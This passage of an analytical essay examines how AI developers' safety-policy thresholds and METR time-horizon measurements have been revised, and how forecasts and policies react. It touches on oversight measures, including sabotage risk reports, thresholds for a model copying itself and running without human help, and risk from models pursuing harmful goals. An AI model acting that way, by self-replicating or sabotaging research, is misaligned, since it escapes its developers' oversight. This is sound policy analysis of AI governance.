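Better evidence would be a document that makes a decision depend on the score, such as a purchasing rule that requires 90% on Verified or a release checklist that compares a model with the human score on FrontierMath. Without such a document, researchers could look at what buyers do. If two models perform equally well on newer tests and cost the same, but customers who read Verified scores prefer the model with the higher Verified score, the retired benchmark is probably still influencing them.

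## Danger thresholds in AI developers' safety policies

AI developers' safety policies come closer than benchmark leaderboards to basing decisions on test results. A policy describes the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions required if a model has them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all revised their policies, in some cases just as models approached the old thresholds.

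### From a dangerous ability to a safeguard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic's staff must choose tests for this ability, such as questions about laboratory procedures, and decide what result would worry them. If a model gets that result, the company needs safeguards, including classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests and better protection against theft of the model's weights.

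Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model with ordinary safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far" from the thresholds. Otherwise, the company had to apply stronger safeguards, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), and confirm that the model did not need more than that.

Nobody can safely test whether a model would help someone carry out a real attack, so developers use rule-out tests. These tests are so easy that a model that fails one almost certainly lacks the dangerous ability, but passing is only weak evidence that a model has it. A board that certifies crane operators could use a similar test, because a candidate who can't lift an empty hook can't lift a wall panel either.

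Rule-out tests become less useful as models improve, because more harmless models pass them. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and all 50 pass the test. If 10% of the 950 harmless models also pass, the developer can clear the 855 that fail, and about a third of the models that pass (50 of 145) are dangerous. If 95% of the harmless models pass, the developer can clear fewer than 50, and only about 5% of the models that pass are dangerous, barely more than the share among all models.

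If a model passes the easy test, its developer can respond by taking precautions, in which case the test's cut-off determines when they begin. The developer can instead look for other evidence that the model is safe, and the old cut-off may then no longer have any effect.

### The numbers in Anthropic's first policy

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, required new tests whenever a model's effective compute grew fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute is training compute adjusted upward for more efficient training methods. The tests were also supposed to leave a sixfold buffer, so that a model would stay below the threshold even with six times its effective compute. If effective compute grew fourfold before the next test, a 1.5-fold buffer would remain.

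Anthropic set one threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. If a model had a 50% success rate across a list of tasks, it would reach the threshold, and Anthropic would have to apply ASL-3 safeguards. Within a year Anthropic had replaced the tasks, explaining that they were placeholders and that the new tests better assessed whether a model could do work that takes an expert two to eight hours. The description of the level outlasted the test, much as a written description of a "proficient" student can remain in use after the exam changes.

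The October 2024 revision removed the automatic consequence. Reaching the autonomy level instead led to further testing and faster preparation of safeguards. Anthropic no longer thought this level of autonomy called for ASL-3, and it admitted that it had originally wanted some threshold while it learned more about the threats. It also stopped naming tests in advance, because a fixed test could miss new risks or be stricter than the real threshold, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

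The same revision dropped the sixfold buffer, which Anthropic said the science of testing could not yet support. It kept the fourfold trigger but extended the three-month interval to six months, because frequent testing had left teams too little time to improve their methods. Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. At that rate, a fourfold increase would take less than five months.

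The fourfold trigger remained after one major rewrite of the policy, but it does not appear in version 3.4. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and analyses a new model separately if it is "significantly more capable" than earlier ones.

### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's figure for the acceleration of AI research has lasted longer. In October 2024, the company added a threshold for models that speed up AI research, because rapid progress could outpace the company's ability to evaluate the risks. One way to reach it was a "dramatic acceleration", defined as two years of progress in one. For effective compute that grew 35-fold a year, this meant roughly 1,000-fold growth (35²) in one year.

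Anthropic has since changed both what has to double and what it compares the result with:

| Version | What has to double | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Growth in effective compute | Average for 2018 to 2024 |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | "AI progress", open to different readings | 2018 to 2024 |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Improvement in overall AI capabilities | The expected rate and the fastest sustained rate, both without significant help from AI |

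This is a replaced measure in the strict sense, because Anthropic announced the changes and kept the number. A ratio can remain valid after some changes of measure, as the percentage of free PSA did. If capability scores rise by the same number of points with each tenfold increase in effective compute, doubling the pace of one doubles the pace of the other. But if each tenfold increase adds fewer points than the last, an unchanged "double" becomes harder to meet.

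The new comparison also makes the threshold harder to reach. Suppose capability scores rose by 10 points a year on average, but by 14 a year during the fastest sustained period. A threshold of double the average would be 20 points a year, while double the fastest rate would be 28.

Version 3.4 also clarified that overall progress must speed up for the threshold to be met, which is a stricter test than whether AI contributes to progress. If AI tools kept progress at 14 points a year when it would otherwise have slowed to 7, they would have doubled the pace, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as met. The company argues that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration. That reason is sensible, but Anthropic made the change about five weeks before publishing a report on whether its models had reached the threshold.

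Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the changes to the thresholds near the beginning. Anthropic concluded that its models had not reached the research threshold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, then examined the company's internal data for 11 weeks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

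According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a likely range of 1.3 to 3. The range's geometric midpoint is √(1.3 × 3), or 1.97, so the estimate doesn't establish whether the true figure is above or below two. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Outsiders can't check this closely because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

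Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it relied on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on current models. A day before the filing, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected doublings as well as observed ones.

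### What the system cards rely on

In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold, though it had not established this. The rule-out tests still affected the decision, since a model that clearly failed them would not have needed the safeguards. In effect, the company lowered its trigger from a model having the dangerous ability to a model possibly having it.

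The tests of AI research skill had less influence. In early 2026 the threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 far exceeded some of the old cut-offs. For example, it sped up the training of a small language model 34-fold, when the cut-off was fourfold. Anthropic wrote in the model's card that most of its automated tests no longer helped to rule the threshold out, and that it was reporting them for completeness. It relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

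The old pass marks therefore appeared in the card but did not determine its conclusion. Employees who use a model every day may notice weaknesses that a test misses, but these 16 were a small group with a stake in its release. Anthropic conceded at the time that ruling out that a model had reached the threshold had become increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

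The threshold still had an effect. For any model that crossed it, the policy required Anthropic to explain in writing the risk that the model might pursue harmful goals and how the company had reduced that risk. Because it was becoming unclear whether new models crossed the threshold, Anthropic had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It published one for Opus 4.6 even though it said the model was below the threshold, taking part of the precaution early, much as it had with Opus 4.

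In February 2026 Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from automated research to be very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the company had not adequately supported this judgment. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), by August Anthropic rated the risk "low", and its best task-based tests had saturated.

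Later cards rely more on comparisons. In the September card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave two main reasons for rating the research risk low: the model remained well below the company's human researchers, and its effect on the pace of research was in line with current trends. The second reason is weak if the trend is accelerating. Later that month, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Mowshowitz.

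The chemical and biological thresholds have also moved away from numbers. Anthropic defines CB-1 as the ability to help people with basic training, and judges that Mythos 5.1 has it. CB-2 is the ability to replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Anthropic revised this definition in May 2026, and suggests comparing a team that uses the new model with one that has only the best AI of 2023, so that the standard doesn't rise as each new model becomes ordinary.

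Anthropic tested for CB-2 by having teams of experts work with Mythos 5.2 on harmless stand-in projects, one involving viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but objects that the company has not explained what result would have changed its mind.

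Without such a figure, the natural comparison is with the previous model, and a small enough step will always look acceptable. Going from 8.4 days to 15 is an increase of 79%. Two more increases of 79% would bring the figure to 48 days, although no model would have improved more than the last in percentage terms. Anthropic could guard against this by publishing, before it tests the next model, a combination of feasibility score and days saved at which it would treat CB-2 as reached.

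### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated models' risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI planned to repeat its tests whenever effective compute doubled. It would release a model only if its risk was medium or lower after safeguards.

In April 2025 OpenAI reduced its capability levels to two. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier to follow, and one with Critical capability could open new routes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

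OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework, choosing to handle it through its rules on model behaviour and its investigations of misuse. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported this as a decision to stop treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. In its February 2025 system card for GPT-4.5, OpenAI had rated the model medium for persuasion and reported tests such as one in which the model tried to persuade another model to give it money. Two months later, in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, it rated only biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The framework did not replace the persuasion threshold, so there was no new scale to carry the old cut-off over to.

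In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objects that the new framework covers only dangers that someone can name and measure in advance. Another critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that the framework includes almost nothing about the tests. Readers have to check the system cards to learn how OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI based this on several days of internal tests and on expert assessments, and did not mention a pass mark. In September it classed Astra as Critical. Like Anthropic with Opus 4, OpenAI was uncertain at first and treated that uncertainty as a reason for caution. But when Anthropic was uncertain whether Mythos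 5.1 had reached CB-2, it treated the model as below the threshold. It released the general version, Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as the previous model.

The two companies also set different thresholds for acceleration. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical self-improvement is met when a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company progressing at three times the earlier pace would be above Anthropic's threshold but well below OpenAI's, although the companies don't measure progress in exactly the same way. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a separate framework for legal requirements in California and the EU, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its approach.

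Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, makes the role of rule-out tests more explicit. It describes "critical capability levels" and sets a lower alert threshold on the tests for each one. Originally the company aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, and the company responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. The lower threshold gives passing the easier test a defined consequence without requiring the company to claim that the model is dangerous. The company also added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion.

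### Whether thresholds move when models reach them

Critics charge that developers redraw their thresholds when models get close. The timing of several changes supports them:

- On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It activated ASL-3 for Opus 4 eight days later.
- On 10 February 2026, the company wrote that it was struggling to rule out the entry-level researcher threshold. Version 3.0 of the policy took effect two weeks later, and the current text no longer includes that threshold.
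- On 8 July 2026, it ruled out one way of reaching the acceleration threshold. METR later found it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed the threshold anyway.

Anthropic said it made the first change because it expected misuse of its models to come mainly from large numbers of users who got around the safeguards, so guarding against a few employees who might steal the weights would make little difference. It has also said the acceleration threshold is difficult to define. Both explanations are plausible. People learn most about a threshold when they have to apply it, so honest revisions would tend to come at the same times as self-serving ones.

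The direction of the changes is more informative than their timing. Anthropic has loosened some thresholds and added others, including the research threshold in 2024 and one for state weapons programmes in 2025. But the thresholds it added were for abilities that models did not yet have, while it removed the entry-level one when models were close to it. A company that revised thresholds only because it had learned more would sometimes tighten one that a model was about to reach. The pattern therefore favours the critics, though three or four changes at one company are not much evidence.

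Some thresholds have held. Anthropic applied ASL-3, OpenAI classed Astra as Critical, and Anthropic declared the acceleration threshold met. But Anthropic had already changed what happens when that last threshold is met. Under its earlier policy, it committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Since version 3.0, the policy has separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic reasons that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

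Under version 3.4, reaching the research threshold obliges Anthropic to get an external review of any risk report with significant redactions. Its plans for that level also include ambitious security projects and detailed logs of its AI development. If it lacks a strong safety argument, the company must delay development, but only when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model or when its competitors' own safety measures are demonstrably strong. A company can more easily declare a threshold met when doing so is unlikely to force a pause. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that a policy that rests on "strong arguments" and that the company can rewrite at any time ultimately depends on trust in the company.

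Outside review can partly replace the numbers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied to METR that many of its conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. But a trust that helps govern Anthropic and can request an external review did not do so for the August report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR's access therefore depended on an invitation.

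### Judging a new model by an old one

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, formalizes comparison with an earlier model. A developer can skip independent external evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than this reference model. The developer may also be excused from publishing summaries of its safety documents, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

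To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant up-to-date benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The developer must also have no reason to expect new kinds of risk. The reference model must normally have completed the code's full risk assessment, but a model released before the code's publication in July 2025 is grandfathered in and can serve as the reference without that assessment.

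The exemption is sensible for a smaller or slightly modified version of a model that the developer has already examined thoroughly, because repeating every test would take up evaluators' time and reveal little. But an old judgement can remain in force after people have lost confidence in the tests behind it. If evaluators cleared the reference model with a rule-out test that they later found to be faulty, the mistake carries over to every model cleared by comparison with it.

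Saturated benchmarks make this more likely, because a more capable new model can get the same score as its reference. A correction like FrontierMath's causes the opposite problem if the developer compares a new score with an old one, because a new model of equal ability would appear more capable than its reference and lose the exemption. That mistake is on the cautious side, and the developer can avoid it by testing both models on the same version.

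The code limits the damage by requiring that the developer have no reasonable grounds to believe the reference model's risks are unacceptable. To apply this condition seriously, a developer would run its newest danger tests on both the reference model and the new one. It can usually do so because it still has the reference model's weights. If better tools or instructions now let the reference model pass a test it would once have failed, the developer should reassess that model before using it to clear another model.

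## Time horizons and forecasts after re-measurement

METR, the non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's risk report, has measured some AI models more than once and published each result. Many forecasters rely on these measurements and put dates on their predictions, so outsiders can check whether a prediction changed when the measurement did.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the human times come from contractors who work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then has each model attempt every task several times and fits a curve to the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives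 a formula that is equivalent to:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

With a 50% horizon h of 12 hours and a slope β of 0.6, close to METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is only about 71 minutes. On the same curve, the model would complete about 40% of tasks that take a person 24 hours. Because the curve is shallow, small changes in its slope can move the 50% point by hours.

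METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) explains that a 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works unsupervised. When models can do a task, they usually finish it much faster than people do. The human times are also for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an experienced employee might need far less time.

### A new set of tasks

In January 2026, METR replaced its original measure, Time Horizon 1.0, with version 1.1. As METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. It re-measured 14 of its 33 models, including these:

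| Model | 50% horizon on 1.0 (minutes) | 50% horizon on 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

This is a replaced measure in the strict sense. METR announced the change and accepted that the new tasks slightly changed what it was estimating. A developer that had promised a safety review for any model that reached a two-hour horizon would have had to review o3 after January but not before, although the model was the same.

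No single multiplier converts an old cut-off to the new scale, because the changes in models' time horizons range from a large fall to a large rise. A three-hour cut-off falls between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 on the old scale, and interpolating between them gives about 4.1 hours on the new one. This figure is rough because the uncertainty in each model's estimate is much larger than the correction. METR's 95% range for Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes on the old tasks and from 170 to 729 minutes on the new ones.

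### The March correction

METR found a mistake in its curve-fitting and corrected it on 3 March 2026. Its software had penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model can do most of the tasks, so a curve that is too shallow falls to 50% success at too long a task length. For example, if a curve passes through 80% success at 70 minutes, the 50% horizon is 11.8 hours with a slope (β) of 0.60 and 14.5 hours with a slope of 0.55.

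The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours as first reported and about 12 hours after the correction. Opus 4.5 was originally estimated at 289 minutes, then revised to 320 in January. Lowering that figure by up to 20% would leave it between 256 and 320 minutes, so the two revisions together may have raised or lowered the original estimate.

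Other reasonable choices would have had larger effects. If METR had left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon would have been about 7.2 hours. In another check, the analyst altered the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones, because occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and moved the 50% point to longer tasks.

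A model's time horizon can cross a cut-off because METR tested it on different tasks or because an analyst fitted a different curve. Anyone who sets a cut-off on a time horizon therefore needs to record the task version and fitting method as well as the number of hours.

### The November update

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new tasks as nearly saturated. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The new measure had thus become less reliable for the strongest models within months of replacing the old one.

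METR published a further revision on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these, models had to design tests METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

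*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal took these figures from another news outlet and notes that most of the human times are estimates. The longer tasks let METR measure stronger models, but they also make the results depend more on its researchers' guesses about how long a person would need.

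### Seven months or three

METR's best-known figure is a doubling time of seven months. People can get very different rates from the same results, depending on the year they start from:

| Models included | Doubling time on 1.0 (days) | Doubling time on 1.1 (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The figures since 2019 match partly because METR did not re-measure the oldest models and used their old values in both columns.

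One forecaster's post, *METR Time Horizons*, treats the January revision as news that progress had sped up from threefold a year to about tenfold. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 110 days, almost exactly the rate measured on the old tasks for models since 2024. About four-fifths of the drop in doubling time from 196 days to 89 comes from starting the trend in 2024, and a fifth comes from the new tasks. A week before releasing version 1.1, METR had also reported sixfold growth in nine months. The forecaster was right to update, but mostly because of the recent models rather than the revision.

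Each doubling of a time horizon may not represent an equal gain in capability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose almost steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend that includes many models from the easier range could make later progress look more predictable than it is.

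### Who kept the old figures

Some writers adopted the corrections quickly. A month after the change, Lee (2026) used the corrected figure of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* and reported an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours.

A summary from the same month, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), gives the corrected 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 alongside two older figures, the seven-month doubling time and the original count of 170 tasks. The 12-hour horizon implies faster progress than that doubling time. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so doubling every seven months would have given it a horizon of at most 6.8 hours. Seven months is still correct as an average since 2019, but it is out of date as the current pace. In February, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*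 (2026) also gave seven months as METR's rate before turning to the newer results.

Even METR's own time-horizon page had an outdated figure. Its FAQ put GPT-5 at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, the version 1.0 value, although the January revision had raised the figure to more than three and a half hours and the page's update log runs to May 2026. The FAQ uses the number to illustrate a point about success rates, so it probably misled few people. But it shows how people can overlook an old value in explanatory text because they don't think of it as data.

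These examples come from a search for outdated figures, so they can't show how common the habit is. Nothing in them suggests that anyone based a decision on an old figure.

### Forecasts that moved

Dated forecasts are better evidence because they show what someone believed before and after a new result. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a member of METR's staff, gives unusually explicit forecasts. At the start of 2026, its author expected the best 50% horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with 40 hours as the 80th percentile. After METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, the author raised the forecast to more than 100 hours.

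Getting from 12 hours in February to 100 in December requires doubling about every 3.3 months. Starting from the uncorrected 14.5 hours, doubling every 3.6 months would have been enough. The March correction therefore made little difference compared with the decision to expect faster growth.

This forecast is hard to score because the tasks it referred to cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so they can't distinguish 24 hours from 100. Astra's time horizon of one working week, about 40 hours, is well below 100, but it was measured on a different set of tasks. A fair comparison would need a result for Opus 4.6 on the November tasks, to show how far the scale had shifted.

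*AGI Progress Journal*, akimakimov's personal record of predictions, also uses the pre-correction value of 870 minutes for Opus 4.6. It calculates from this when a model would reach a time horizon of 60 hours, a milestone from the AI 2027 scenario. At the journal's current doubling time of 77 days, reaching 60 hours takes 158 days from 870 minutes and 179 days from the corrected 719. The error makes the forecast three weeks too early, which is small compared with the eight months between the journal's forecast and the scenario's later date.

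### Three changes in one update

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available" for extrapolating to very capable AI. Witkin disagrees, partly because the tasks need no cooperation with others and rarely penalize mistakes. A group that relies this heavily on a measure should update its forecasts when the measure changes.

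They did change, but the project altered its data source, its doubling time and the horizon it required in a single update. The new forecast date alone does not reveal how much each contributed. A simplified calculation with METR's figures gives an idea of the likely sizes:

time to reach the milestone = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon)

Suppose a forecaster starts from Opus 4.5 and requires a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. The forecaster then adopts METR's January values and finally halves the requirement:

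| Step | Current horizon (minutes) | Doubling time (days) | Required horizon (hours) | Days to milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 289 | 165 | 167 | 844 |
| New starting value | 320 | 165 | 167 | 820 |
| New doubling time | 320 | 131 | 167 | 651 |
| Lower requirement | 320 | 131 | 83.5 | 520 |

The new starting value moves the forecast date 24 days earlier, the new doubling time 169 days and the lower requirement 131 days. These inputs are not the AI Futures Project's, and its model may not follow such a simple curve. The split also depends on the order of the changes. If the forecaster had halved the requirement first, that step would have moved the date 165 days earlier.

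The first two changes are hard to separate even in principle, since both came from METR's new tasks. The required horizon, by contrast, is the cut-off in this forecast, a judgement about how capable a model must be to do a certain job, and METR's re-measurement gives no direct reason to halve it. But if the new tasks are easier or harder than old tasks of the same length, the forecaster does need to convert the requirement. If a project published its forecast after each change, readers could see whether it had converted the old requirement, chosen a new one, or kept it.

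Separate pieces of news also often arrive at the same time. In November 2026 METR published both the new tasks and its study of research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz writes that the Anthropic study persuaded many people to expect faster progress, although he changed his own view only slightly because he had already revised it. Someone who shortened a forecast that month might have been responding to either publication.

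The most serious challenge to these forecasts concerns what they predict, rather than how they are calculated. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares them with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He estimates that the 80% success horizon on real work is about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment for faulty or unclear requests, and 9 minutes for Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. Part of the gap arises because experts who know a project can be up to ten times faster than METR's contractors, but even a full tenfold difference would leave a three- to fourfold gap.

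Naam also finds that the gap is growing. If so, no fixed multiplier would convert METR's hours into an employee's hours. A forecaster who chose a required horizon with METR's tasks in mind should not apply it unchanged to a company's internal records, where it would be a far stricter requirement.

### A question that cannot be updated

Forecasters can revise their predictions, but the question they are answering usually stays fixed. Metaculus, a forecasting website, opened a question in 2020 about when someone would announce the first "weakly general" AI system. A single system must be able to:

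- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
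- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

At least three of these are obsolete as measures of leading systems. The Loebner contest last took place in 2019. Language models mastered Winograd schemas years ago, and OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored around the 89th percentile in SAT mathematics. The game is still a useful test of how quickly a system learns an unfamiliar task, though a modern model has probably read descriptions of every room.

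Each condition remains decisive because the system has to meet all four. The SAT condition is the clearest case. A model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly seen more than ten SAT exams, so even a perfect score would not count. To meet the condition, a developer would have to filter its training data for a test from which it no longer learns anything. The first two conditions are more flexible. The first asks for a test "of the type" that would win a defunct prize, so a newer test can qualify, and the second allows a comparable set of Winograd problems.

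The forecast date partly reflects whether anyone will run the tests. If a system could already meet every condition, and there were a 20% chance each year that someone would demonstrate this, the expected wait would be five years. A reader who took the date as a prediction about capability would expect the capability five years too late.

Metaculus could replace the outdated tests, but that would change the question earlier forecasters had answered. Someone who predicted in 2020 that the date would be 2035, because of the limit on SAT exams, may have been right about the original question. Removing the limit in 2026 could make that person look badly wrong and reward someone who had ignored the wording. It would also make forecasts from before and after the change hard to compare, because a sudden jump to an earlier date might come from the new criteria or from new evidence about AI.

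Here the weakened measure has stayed in place for a good reason, unlike a stale number in an article. Keeping it helps people judge how well the forecasters did, but it makes the question less useful to readers who want to know about AI. Metaculus can serve both groups by leaving the old question unchanged and opening a second one with current tests. If the same people forecast both for a year or two, the difference between their answers would show how many years the old wording adds to the forecast.
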